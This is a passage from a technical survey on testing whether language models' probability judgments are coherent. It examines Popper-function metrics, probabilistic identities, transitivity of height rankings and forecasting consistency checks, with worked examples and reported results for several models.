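The good complement score is to be expected, since both credences come from the same gap. The much larger Qwen model did badly when Li and colleagues tested it on negations, but it had to answer two differently worded questions, so the good score doesn't show that these small models handle negation better.

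Betz and Richardson suggest that the poor reflexivity score is an artefact of the training texts. Writers almost never repeat themselves, so a model hardly ever sees a text like "aRb aRb" and isn't trained to fill the gap in "aRb a ? b". This is plausible, and self-training would presumably not help, since the models generate text like the text they were trained on.

For transitivity, Betz and Richardson report that some models violated more than 15% of the constraints before self-training. The 2022 experiment used 120 corpora, 600 steps of self-training and no added corpus sentences. Its worst models initially violated one constraint in five. Where 15 authors held very different views and could only compare nearby names, the violation rate fell from roughly 15% to under 4% during self-training. Models that started out more inconsistent improved more, as did those whose authors disagreed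 more or left more to inference. With 25 authors, the models trained on the most diverse corpora ended up with fewer violations than those whose authors largely agreed.

Betz and Richardson found that self-training first made credences much less extreme and then gradually made them more extreme again. This can't explain the fall in violations from 15% to under 4%. In 2022 they took three sentences that can't all be true and counted a violation if the two lowest credences added up to more than 1. If all credences move towards 0.5 by the same factor, every such sum stays on the same side of 1 and the count doesn't change. The credences must therefore have changed relative to one another. Less extreme credences could reduce violations of the 2023 inequality, because a model with a credence of 0.5 in everything satisfies it.

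### Where the violations come from

Betz and Richardson explain the transitivity violations with a paradox from voting theory. They found that a model's credence in a sentence is close to the share of authors who believe it when most authors express a view on it. The mean squared difference was between 0.010 and 0.024 for such sentences, but as high as 0.197 for sentences on which no author expressed a view. The majority view can be inconsistent even when each author is consistent. If three authors rank the players abc, bca and cab, there is a two-thirds majority for each of "a is taller than b", "b is taller than c" and "c is taller than a". Across the models, the rate of violations in the credences correlated with the rate in the authors' vote shares (r = 0.54).

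This explains violations of their transitivity rules but not probabilistic incoherence. The same three rankings produced the coherent credences of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 above. If every author has a complete ranking, each vote share is the probability that an author drawn at random agrees with the statement, so the shares always form a probability distribution. The shares can become incoherent when authors leave out comparisons that their other statements imply, as in the corpora limited to nearby names. The failures of commutation and multiplication need another explanation.

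Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, also notes that a mixture of coherent credences is coherent, but shows that disagreement among authors can cause incoherence in another way. Suppose half the authors assert a statement, half deny it, and the two camps tend to write in different styles. A model that predicts their texts perfectly might give the statement a probability of 0.7 after a prompt in one style and 0.3 after a prompt in the other. Both numbers are correct as predictions of text, but anyone who buys a bet on the statement at 0.3 and sells the same bet at 0.7 gains 0.4 whether or not the statement is true. Betz and Richardson's authors have no such styles, but the order of their sentences carries information because conclusions follow premises. This may be one reason the models' credences depended on the order of the condition.

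### Entailment and credences near zero

The entailment score was poor, and self-training didn't improve it. When premises imply a sentence, the model's credence in the sentence given the premises should be 1, but it was often well below that. Betz and Richardson found that this happened mostly with sentences the model firmly disbelieved initially. For other sentences the conditional credence was close to 1, and supposing the premises nearly always raised the credence in the conclusion.

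They conclude that the credences fit the entailments well after all, partly because their entailment condition exempts sentences with a credence of 0. The breakdown is informative, but the exemption is hard to justify in a test based on Popper functions. If premises imply a conclusion, a Popper function assigns the conclusion probability 1 given those premises, even when the premises and conclusion both have an unconditional probability of 0. Handling such cases is the main reason to use Popper's axioms. Even under the ratio formula, a credence close to 0 wouldn't be exempt.

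### Learning something that contradicts the corpus

After the 300 steps, Betz and Richardson gave each model a new sentence that contradicted something all 15 authors agreed on. In the main version of the experiment, they continued self-training and included the new sentence in a fifth of the prompts.

The models came to believe the new sentence fully. Their Popper scores didn't get significantly worse, but their entailment score did. Transitivity violations also became significantly more frequent, though smaller on average, in models trained on texts by authors who could state everything they believed.

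Two of the three Bayesian metrics improved, though neither got close to 0. The credence in A and the credence in A given E moved towards each other, as they should. This happened partly because the credence in A moved towards the earlier conditional credence, which is proper Bayesian learning. It also happened because the conditional credence moved away from its earlier value, which violates conditionalization and made the third metric worse. Betz and Richardson call the models "at most, noisy Bayesian agents".

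The models' reactions also depended on how many other shared beliefs the new sentence contradicted. If the corpus's authors agree on the order a, b, c, d, e, f, swapping the neighbours c and d still gives a consistent ranking, but putting f before c contradicts other shared beliefs, such as cRd and dRf taken together. Models accepted the first kind of sentence faster and changed fewer of their other credences in response. The comparison is confounded, because deeply embedded beliefs only exist in corpora where the authors agree on a lot, and models trained on those corpora have more extreme credences anyway. The same model, given similar evidence, also sometimes reacted very differently from one run to the next, and Betz and Richardson can't say why.

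They also tried other ways of introducing the new sentence:

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the sentence to texts the model has just written | About as good as the main version, perhaps slightly better |
| Add it to sets of the model's earlier beliefs, with no new writing | Uninformative credences, transitivity scores more than four times as high |
| Train on the sentence alone | Popper and consistency scores much worse |

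Betz and Richardson infer that self-training is essential for learning a new fact without becoming incoherent. The last version supports this only weakly, because repeatedly training a network on a single sentence would probably damage it. The version with earlier beliefs is a better comparison, but it changes two things at once, because the texts are no longer new and are sets of beliefs instead of arguments. Perhaps any supply of well-argued texts would do. Betz and Richardson propose replacing the model's texts with texts written by fixed rules, which would test whether the texts must come from the model itself.

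### From tiny models to large ones

Betz and Richardson acknowledge that their artificial language has almost no grammar and none of the ambiguity of English. They also acknowledge that they tested one architecture in one size, on corpora with a few patterns of agreement, and didn't vary how the models generated their texts. They suggest repeating the work with a richer artificial language, then with a small part of English, and then with models trained on ordinary text.

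No later study appears to have computed the four Popper metrics for a large language model. Researchers who cite the experiment have used other scores. Li and colleagues average absolute gaps, and Andrews and Sarkar calculate how much a bettor could be sure of winning. Betz and Richardson had to weaken the multiplication rule, but the obstacle that forced them to do so is smaller for models that work in English, because a tester can ask about "A and B" directly. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, estimates conditional probabilities both directly and from joint statements.

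Some researchers have tested individual conditions on larger models under other names. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) includes a test of the weakened multiplication condition with no background text. One example asks how likely the Republicans are to win the 2024 presidential election, how likely they are to win the popular vote, and how likely each is given the other. Multiplying the probability of either event by the probability of the other given that event should produce the same result. The score is the square root of the gap between the two products, so the threshold of 0.2 for a strong violation corresponds to a gap of 0.04. GPT-4 exceeded the threshold in 58.8% of cases with sampling randomness set to zero, compared with 10.9% for negation. The small models also did better on complements, which they passed, than on multiplication, which they failed,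 although their method made complements easy. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the small misfits that Potash found for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on the law of total probability suggest that current models would do better on multiplication too.

*CONTESTS* (2024) applies the same equation to missing words instead of statements. In its toy example, a model gives the second word probability 0.9 on its own and the first word probability 0.9 given the second, so the pair has probability 0.81. But the model also gives the first word probability 0.1 on its own and the second word probability 0.1 given the first, so the same pair has probability 0.01. Commutation is related to exchangeability, the requirement that the order of observations such as coin tosses makes no difference to a prediction. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports that pretrained language models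 don't in general satisfy the equations that follow from exchangeability.

Dragonevskiy used a different method to train larger models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, to be coherent. Before training, a bettor could exploit differences between question formats, and between statements and their negations, for a guaranteed profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked. Dragonevskiy trained the models against an opponent that looks for such bets, with a penalty equal to the opponent's profit. This cut the profit from negations by a factor of about 100, but in half of the runs the models ended up with uninformative credences. Adding a calibration term to the training objective prevented this collapse without reducing accuracy. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter model combined almost no measurable incoherence with near-maximal confidence on most questions, which Dragonevskiy attributes partly to degeneration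 and not to better-founded credences.

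## What the Popper metrics can and cannot detect

Coherent credences score 0 on all four of Betz and Richardson's Popper metrics, so a model that scores above 0 on any of them has incoherent credences. Some very incoherent credences also score 0 on all four, because satisfying the metrics' four equations is necessary for coherence but not sufficient. One can find such credences by making up rules for assigning them and calculating the scores.

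### Rules that ignore the condition

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 in every sentence, whatever the condition. It passes commutation because 0.5 equals 0.5, complement because 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and multiplication because both products are 0.25. It fails only reflexivity, where each triple contributes (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25.

A model can also ignore the condition but have a different fixed credence q(A) in each sentence A, with q(not A) = 1 − q(A). Changing the order of the condition doesn't change this model's credences, and the multiplication score compares q(A) × q(B) with q(B) × q(A), which are equal. Again, only the reflexivity score is above 0.

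| Rule | Reflexivity | Commutation | Complement | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everything | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 for everything | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed credence per sentence, condition ignored | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed credence, unless the condition contains the sentence or its negation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The range in the third row assumes that the sample contains sentences and their negations equally often. The second row shows that the metrics don't need a separate test for the first condition on Koons's list, that not every probability is 1, because the complement score covers it.

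Betz and Richardson's models all did badly on reflexivity. Even if the training texts are to blame, the metric is still needed, because a model can pass the other three by ignoring conditions.

This also complicates the main result about self-training, that the commutation and multiplication scores improved. Both scores would improve if a model's credences depended less on the condition, or if they all moved towards 0.5. Betz and Richardson plot the scores separately for models with more and less extreme credences, which helps to compare models but not to explain a change within one run. Weaker dependence on the condition can't be the whole explanation, though, because supposing the new evidence still made a large difference for some sentences after self-training.

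### A perfect score for impossible heights

The rule in the last row of the table makes one change to the fixed credences. If the condition contains A, the credence in A becomes 1. If the condition contains "not A", it becomes 0. Otherwise it stays at q(A). The four scores are then as follows:

- Reflexivity is 0 because the credence in A given A is 1.
- Commutation is 0 because the rule only looks at which sentences the condition contains, not at their order.
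- Complement is 0 because the credences in A and "not A" are q(A) and 1 − q(A), or else 1 and 0.
- Multiplication is 0 because unrelated sentences A and B don't affect each other, so both sides equal Bel(A | C) × Bel(B | C). If B is "not A", both sides are 0.

These scores hold for every triple, so a larger sample wouldn't change them. Now let the fixed credences be 0.9 in "a is taller than b", 0.9 in "b is taller than c" and 0.1 in "a is taller than c". No probability distribution over rankings can produce them. If a is not taller than c, at least one of the first two sentences must be false, and the probability of that is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the credence in "a is taller than c" must be at least 0.8.

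This is a case of a general theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits to Patrick Suppes. Define the uncertainty of a statement as 1 minus its probability. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. (Here, the transitivity of "taller than" counts as a further premise, with uncertainty 0.)

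The error is also large in money terms. Someone with these credences would pay 90 cents each for three bets that pay $1: that a is taller than b, that b is taller than c, and that c is taller than a. No ranking makes all three true, so she pays $2.70 and gets back at most $2.

The scores don't detect this because the same credences would be fine for a different subject. If three coins are independent, and two land heads 90% of the time and the third 10%, then credences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 in heads are correct, and learning how one coin landed should not change the credences for the others. The rule treats each comparison of heights as a separate coin. The four equations don't distinguish coins from heights, because they involve only negation and the joining of sentences.

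Constraints are syntactic if they follow from the form of sentences and semantic if they follow from what the sentences are about. All probability theory needs semantic constraints. For example, Kolmogorov's third axiom applies to statements that can't both be true, but it doesn't specify which statements those are. Probability theory presupposes logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites the logician Ernest Adams. To test whether credences about heights are coherent, a tester has to supply the logic of heights.

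With that logic added, the four equations would be enough in principle. If they held for every triple, with texts C of any length, and no consistent text had credence 0, then multiplying conditional credences in any order would give the same probability distribution over which sentences are true. If the model also had credence 1 in everything the condition implied, that distribution would give probability 0 to every combination that isn't a ranking.

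### Adding the logic of heights

Betz and Richardson's logical alignment scores (which they call consistency metrics) supply the missing constraints. The entailment score detects the impossible heights. Given the two premises, the credence in "a is taller than c" should be 1 but is 0.1, which contributes 0.81 to the score.

Betz and Richardson's transitivity rule also flags the example, since 0.1 is less than 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The rule can also flag coherent credences, because its threshold is higher than the one probability theory sets. For credences p and r in the premises, probability theory requires a credence of at least p + r − 1 in the conclusion, while the rule requires at least p × r, which is higher by (1 − p) × (1 − r). With premises at 0.9, the two thresholds are 0.80 and 0.81, so false alarms are rare. With premises at 0.5, they are 0 and 0.25, so a violation is weak evidence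 of incoherence.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, use the threshold from probability theory as one of several tests of preferences. They had 20 open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3, choose between pairs of gambles and read the choice probabilities from the first token. Many of the models violated transitivity substantially. Choice probabilities aren't credences, so this result doesn't show that the models have incoherent beliefs about orderings, but the same inequality would work for beliefs.

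The multiplication score could also detect semantic errors if the sample contained the right triples. Take a model that has credence 1 in whatever its condition implies and 0 in whatever its condition rules out, but otherwise keeps the fixed credences of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. It passes the entailment test. Now let C be "a is taller than b", A be "b is taller than c" and B be "a is taller than c":

- Bel(A | BC) × Bel(B | C) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
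- Bel(B | AC) × Bel(A | C) = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

The squared difference is 0.66, which is very large. But Betz and Richardson draw their triples at random from a language with 200 names. If every sentence is equally likely, the chance that A, B and a one-sentence C all compare the same three players is about one in a million, so a sample of 1,024 triples will almost certainly contain no such case. Even A and B have only a 2% chance of sharing a player.

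The commutation and multiplication failures in the experiment therefore came almost entirely from conditions about other players. These are real failures, because coherent credences would satisfy the equations in those cases too. But the scores hardly test whether a model combines related facts correctly, which is what most people would want to know. Choosing triples that share players would fix this without changing the formulas.

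### Conjunctions and small credences

Betz and Richardson's multiplication condition is Bayes' theorem in another form. Dividing both sides by Bel(B | C) gives

Bel(A | BC) = Bel(B | AC) × Bel(A | C) / Bel(B | C)

which is the usual rule for reversing a conditional probability. Popper's own multiplication rule also contains the probability of "A and B", and this term has disappeared. As a result, the score can't detect any error a model makes about conjunctions themselves.

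Suppose a model has credences of 0.5 in rain, 0.4 in wind, 0.75 in rain given wind and 0.6 in wind given rain. It passes because 0.5 × 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.75 both equal 0.3. But when asked how likely it is to be both rainy and windy, the model may answer 0.6, which is twice the correct figure and higher than its credence in either rain or wind. Leaving out this question is harmless for Betz and Richardson's small models, but not for a model that answers questions in English.

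Squaring the difference between two products also gives little weight to large relative differences when the products are small. If one product is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 and the other is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, one route makes A and B together four times as likely as the other does, but the squared difference is only about 0.00006. Products of 0.56 and 0.45 differ by less than a quarter but contribute 0.0121, which is over 200 times as much.

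Other measures treat small probabilities differently. Hess and Levine discuss quantifying incoherence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Betz and Richardson use for their Bayesian metrics but not for their Popper metrics. The divergence is about 0.006 between 0.01 and 0.0025 and about 0.024 between 0.56 and 0.45, so by this measure the second error is only four times as large as the first. The better choice of measure depends on what the credences are for. Someone who buys $1 bets loses less than a cent by confusing 0.0025 with 0.01, but someone who plans for rare disasters could prepare for four times as many as they should, or a quarter as many.

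### Conditions with a credence of zero

Popper's axioms go beyond the ratio formula only when a condition has probability 0, so the Popper metrics may not test anything specific to Popper functions.

The Popper metrics don't test contradictory conditions, because C is always consistent and a random B very rarely contradicts it. The gap-filling method couldn't test them anyway, because a Popper function assigns 1 to both A and "not A" given a contradiction, whereas a model's probabilities for the letters R and S in the same gap can't add up to more than 1. Separate questions would work better. For example, a tester could ask for the model's credence in "not A" given A. On the axioms that Brickhill and Horsten use, if that credence is below 1, all the model's credences given A must obey the ordinary probability axioms, and if it is 1, they must all be 1.

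Consistent conditions with a credence of exactly 0 hardly occur either, because a language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability. Credences close to 0 are more common, since C has to be consistent but doesn't have to be believable. In the corpora with the most agreement, the authors share a ranking of 150 of the 200 names, and a random sentence has a 28% chance of contradicting it, compared with about 0.1% in the corpora with the least agreement. Some of the scores therefore include many conditions that the model firmly rejects, but they average these with all the others. Reporting them separately would be easy and probably worthwhile, because the entailment failures were concentrated among sentences the models disbelieved.

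Separate reporting would not solve the problem of small products. If a model's credence in B is 0.001, changing its credence in A given B from 0 to 1 changes the product by only 0.001 and barely changes the score. The multiplication score is therefore least sensitive to credences under nearly impossible suppositions, which are the experiment's closest match to the cases Popper's axioms are meant for.

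### Exact tests and the case for proxies

Betz and Richardson describe their metrics as computable proxies for the distance to the nearest coherent credences, and don't claim that the metrics are complete. For a sentence and its negation alone, the complement score determines this distance. If the two credences add up to 1 + d, the nearest coherent pair is lower by d/2 each, so the squared distance is d²/2, which is half the complement score. The other metrics have no such simple link to the distance, but a violation of any of them still shows that the credences are incoherent. The made-up rules weaken the case for calling a model coherent because its scores are low, but they don't cast doubt on the finding that the models were incoherent before self-training.

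An exact test for 200 names is infeasible, even for unconditional credences. For up to five players, it is enough to check that credences in opposite comparisons add up to 1 and that every set of three players satisfies the transitivity inequality with the threshold p + r − 1. With six players, a to f, these checks are not enough. For example, a model could be certain that d is taller than b and c, that e is taller than a and c, and that f is taller than a and b, and have a credence of 0.5 in every other comparison. Every set of three players would pass. But if a were taller than d and b taller than e, then a would be taller than d, d than b, b than e and e than a, which is impossible. By the same argument, at most one of the statements "a is taller than d", "b is taller than e" and "c is taller than f" can be true. The model's credences in them should therefore add up to at most 1, but they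 add up to 1.5.

The number of extra inequalities grows very quickly with the number of players. According to *On the Linear Ordering Problem and the Rankability of Data* (2021), six players require 480 more, and the complete list for seven has 87,472 entries. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues report in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) that eight players need at least 488,602,996 and that nobody has a complete list. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) proves that the general problem is NP-hard, so no method can solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

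For small groups of players, a tester can avoid using the inequalities. Eight players have 40,320 possible rankings and 28 pairs to compare, and a standard optimisation program can search for weights on the rankings that match the 28 credences as closely as possible. Davis-Stober and colleagues make the search smaller by representing a distribution over rankings as a flow through a network. If each route through the network builds a ranking one player at a time, eight players need only 1,024 links. Repeating the search for many random groups of eight would give the actual distance from each group's credences to the nearest coherent ones, and would detect both the impossible heights and the example with three pairs.

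## Zhu and Griffiths's identities on stated probability judgments

A chat model can answer questions about "A and B" and "A or B", so a tester can check rules that Betz and Richardson's artificial language could not express. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, checked such rules with a method that Fintan Costello and Paul Watts introduced in 2014 to study people. They found that four chat models were incoherent in much the same way as people. Those models are now old and later tests have revised the finding, but the method is still useful because it separates bias from noise.

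### Sums that should equal zero

A probabilistic identity is a sum of judgments, some added and some subtracted, that equals 0 for any coherent set of credences. The tester elicits each judgment separately and does the arithmetic afterwards. One identity is the addition rule with everything moved to one side:

Z1 = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

Credences of 0.5 in rain, 0.4 in wind, 0.3 in both and 0.7 in at least one are incoherent and give Z1 = −0.1. The negative value means that the credences in "both" and "at least one" are together too high relative to the credences in rain and wind.

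Zhu and Griffiths used eight identities, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) write out in *The Bayesian Sampler*, an earlier paper on human judgment. The last column below gives the number of added judgments minus the number of subtracted ones.

| Identity | Sum that should equal 0 | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Z1 | P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 0 |
| Z2 | P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B) | 0 |
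| Z3 | P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) | 1 |
| Z4 | P(B) + P(A and not B) − P(A or B) | 1 |
| Z5 | P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) | 1 |
| Z6 | P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(B) | 1 |
| Z7 | P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(A or B) | 2 |
| Z8 | P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) + 2 × P(A and B) − P(A) − P(B) | 2 |

### The experiment

Testing all eight identities takes only six judgments per pair of events. Zhu and Griffiths collected them for 24 pairs from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA 2. Twelve pairs were about the weather, such as "icy" and "snowy", and the models judged how likely each was on a randomly selected day in England in 2025. The other twelve were mostly political and economic, such as Britain and Greece having left the EU by 2025. The instructions asked for a number between 0 and 1 and no other text, so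 the models couldn't reason in writing before they answered.

Zhu and Griffiths ran the models at temperatures 0 and 1. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At 0 the model picks the most probable token, and at 1 it draws tokens with the probabilities it has computed. They submitted every prompt five times at temperature 1.

In people, Z1 and Z2 average about 0, Z3 to Z6 average above 0, and Z7 and Z8 average about twice as far above 0. Zhu and Griffiths plot the models' deviations and report that the deviations depend on the surplus in the same way in all four models. The larger model in each family deviated less than the smaller one, but none was fully coherent. In the first version of the paper, Zhu and Griffiths also report that the higher temperature made the models slightly more incoherent.

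### Why the deviations grow with the surplus

A pull towards the middle would produce this pattern. Suppose that a model has coherent credences but states each of them as

(1 − 2d) × P + d

where d is the strength of the pull. With d = 0.1, a credence of 0 becomes 0.1, a credence of 1 becomes 0.9, and 0.5 stays where it is.

| Statement | Coherent credence | Stated, with d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 | 0.50 |
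| Wind | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Rain and wind | 0.3 | 0.34 |
| Rain or wind | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Rain and no wind | 0.2 | 0.26 |
| Wind and no rain | 0.1 | 0.18 |

For the stated numbers, Z1 is still 0, but Z3 = 0.50 + 0.18 − 0.58 = 0.10 and Z7 = 0.26 + 0.18 + 0.34 − 0.58 = 0.20. The coherent parts always cancel, leaving d for each added judgment and −d for each subtracted one, so the deviation is d times the surplus of added over subtracted judgments.

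Random errors behave differently. If a model's answers scatter evenly around coherent values, Z3 is sometimes above 0 and sometimes below, and its average over many pairs approaches 0. A pass rate, such as the share of pairs for which Z3 is within 0.05 of 0, would be poor for both the noisy model and the biased one. The signed average tells them apart. (Squared and one-sided scores lack this advantage, because noise can only raise them.)

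Opposite errors cancel in a signed average, so an average of 0 doesn't establish coherence. People's Z1, for example, averages about 0, but Zhu and colleagues note that it deviates predictably for individual pairs of events. A tester should therefore report the size of the deviations as well as their average.

The pull also doesn't affect the most common coherence test, because if a model states P(A) and P(not A) with the same d, the two numbers still add up to exactly 1. Zhu and Griffiths's identities can therefore reveal a bias that this test would miss.

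A model that overstated every probability by 0.1 would produce the same deviations of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 as a pull towards the middle, but its credences in a statement and its negation would add up to 1.2. Zhu and Griffiths asked about negations only inside conjunctions, never for P(not A) alone, so the eight identities can't distinguish the pull from general overstatement. People's credences in a statement and its negation generally add up to about 1, which favours the pull, but for the four models this was an assumption.

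### Repeated judgments

When people judge the same event several times, their answers vary most if the average is near 0.5 and least if it is near 0 or 1, so a plot of the variance against the average forms an upside-down U. Zhu and Griffiths found the same shape in all four models. The larger models' curves were lower, because their answers were more consistent, and wider, because their averages came closer to 0 and 1.

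The curve's shape alone is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the probability scale nearly guarantees that shape. Numbers between 0 and 1 with mean m can't have a variance above m × (1 − m), which is 0.25 at a mean of 0.5 and about 0.02 at a mean of 0.02. The curve's height and width are more informative.

### The Bayesian Sampler

Zhu and Griffiths explain both patterns with the Bayesian Sampler, a model of human judgment that Zhu had developed with Sanborn and Chater. It assumes that someone who wants to know how likely rain is has no stored number to look up. Instead:

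1. She recalls or imagines N days and counts the rainy ones, S.
2. She doesn't use the plain share S/N, because small samples make it extreme. A single remembered day that was rainy would give a probability of 1.
3. She combines the count with a prior, an expectation she had before recalling anything. The model uses a symmetric prior, which works like adding β imaginary rainy days and β imaginary dry ones. Her judgment is (S + β) / (N + 2β).

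With one rainy day and β = 1, the judgment is 2/3. Her average judgment follows the pull formula above with d = β / (N + 2β), so eight remembered days and β = 1 give the pull of 0.1 in the table. The variance of her judgments is N × P × (1 − P) / (N + 2β)², which is largest when P is 0.5. For a fixed β, more samples weaken the pull, and once N is above 2β they also lower the variance. This fits what Zhu and Griffiths saw in the larger models. On this account, people give up some coherence for accuracy, since the prior usually improves estimates from small samples.

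In Costello and Watts's rival explanation, people do use the plain share but misremember each day with probability d, so they count some dry days as rainy and some rainy days as dry. The average judgment is again (1 − 2d) × P + d. These errors don't average out, because they occur before the days are counted and move the share towards one half.

The Bayesian Sampler and the misremembering account predict the same averages for all eight identities and differ only on conditional credences. Zhu and colleagues list ten more identities that include conditional credences. One of them, P(A | B) × P(B) − P(B | A) × P(A), is Betz and Richardson's multiplication condition without a background text. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 students about two pairs of closely related weather descriptions, "icy" and "frosty", and "normal" and "typical". For four identities on which the misremembering account predicts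 0, seven of the eight averages differed from 0 in the direction that the Bayesian Sampler predicts. With 84 students and less closely related descriptions, the averages for the same identities were mostly indistinguishable from 0. Zhu and Griffiths didn't ask the language models any conditional questions, and they acknowledge that their data can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because, if the order of the observations in a text doesn't matter, predicting the next word is mathematically equivalent to Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity. They take this quantity to be the probability of the event. They concede that the condition on order, called exchangeability, may fail for tokens, as it does in pretrained models.

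A bigger gap in the argument is that Bayesian inference alone doesn't cause incoherence, as Zhu and colleagues say in their paper on people. The Bayesian Sampler is incoherent because it applies the same prior to every question, and uniform priors about "rain and wind", "rain and no wind" and "rain" are inconsistent with one another. A consistent prior over the four combinations of rain and wind would make all the identities average 0. Zhu and Griffiths would need to explain why a language model should start from the same symmetric prior for each new question, since the training objective doesn't provide a reason.

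A model could also produce these deviations in a much simpler way, by sometimes answering 0.5 whatever the question. As Zhu and Griffiths note, someone who answers 0.5 to everything gets 0 for Z1 and Z2, 0.5 for Z3 to Z6 and 1 for Z7 and Z8. This is the Bayesian Sampler with no samples, and they treat it as the upper limit of incoherence. (Any other constant gives the same pattern on a smaller or larger scale.) They reply that people and models rarely give one fixed answer, but a model could do so only some of the time. If it answered 0.5 to a random fifth of the questions and gave coherent credences to the rest, its average answer would be 0.8 × P + 0.1, which is exactly the pull in the table. The identities can't be used to distinguish these occasional answers of 0.5 from the effect of a prior.

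### Later models

Zhu and Griffiths suggest that the human-like pattern is inherent in models that predict one token at a time. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found little of it in GPT-5, a newer model of this kind. They asked the model 78 questions about which states Trump and Biden would win in 2020, and repeated the session 553 times, each time giving it the age, gender, education and home state of a real person who had answered the same questions before the election.

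| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from 1: Trump and Biden winning one state | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Mean distance from 1: the four outcomes for two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| Conjunctions judged likelier than one of their parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |

The second row tests for the pull, because pulled credences in four exclusive outcomes add up to 1 + 2d. GPT-5's result would require a d of about 0.0005. The pull alone can't explain the human figure, because even a person who answered 0.5 to every question would be off by only 1.

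However, GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers. The six questions about single states came first, so the answers that had to add up to 1 were always visible together. Most conjunctions came after those answers were no longer visible, and GPT-5's remaining errors were in how its answers for conjunctions compared with those for single states. GPT-5 could also reason before answering, unlike the models of 2024. The result shows that a chat model can avoid the human pattern under these conditions, but not that its credences would be coherent if elicited in separate sessions.

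Li and colleagues questioned their models separately, and their results don't show one shared bias. A pull of d makes the credences in three exclusive labels add up to 1 + d. Jev's sums averaged 1.14 and exceeded 1 for 159 of 160 items. A pull of 0.14 would also lower the credence in "one of the other two labels" by 0.047, close to the 0.043 they measured. But it should lower the credence in "not this label" by the same amount, and Jev's answers to that question were 0.007 too high. Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for the three labels added up to only 0.71, the opposite of the human pattern. Its stated probabilities, the closest match to what Zhu and Griffiths collected, were too low by 0.030 per label on one dataset and too high by 0.072 on the other.

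In Potash's test of the law of total probability, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give direct answers above the average calculated from their other answers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to give direct answers below it. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no tendency in either direction. In most of the models, this tendency was a small part of the persistent misfit, which mainly varied from item to item.

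This is good evidence against a universal bias in one direction, but it is weak evidence about a pull towards the middle, which a test of the law of total probability can barely detect. In the rain and wind example, the pull of 0.1 shifts Z3 by 0.1 but shifts the gap between P(rain) and the weighted average of P(rain | wind) and P(rain | no wind) by less than 0.01. Zhu and Griffiths's 24 pairs need only 144 questions, so it would be easy to check whether the pull is still there by repeating them in separate sessions on a current model, with P(not A) and P(not B) added.

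## Consistency checks for language models that forecast events

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr tested the coherence of forecasts by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. Their checks covered the weakened multiplication condition, negations, paraphrases, and quantities that can only change in one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record. Randomness explained little of the inconsistency. When they asked GPT-3.5 Turbo the same question four times, its answers differed strongly in 6% of cases, compared with about 30% for four paraphrases. When they told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering, strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negations, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrases and from 58.8% to 68.6% on the multiplication condition. Each check had its own scoring formula, so scores from different checks are hard to compare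 or add up.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the list to ten checks and replaced the separate formulas with two scores that apply to every check.

### The ten checks

Here P(A) is the probability that the model states for A when asked about A alone.

| Check | Condition |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(B) if A and B are equivalent |
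| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B \| A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B \| A) × P(C \| A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
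| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A \| B) × P(B) + P(A \| not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

Several of these checks are Popper's conditions with no background supposition. The conditional check is his multiplication rule, and it includes the probability of "A and B", which Betz and Richardson had to leave out. The double conditional check applies the rule twice. The negation check is the complement rule, and the upper limit in the "and" check is Popper's fourth axiom. The expected evidence check is the law of total probability.

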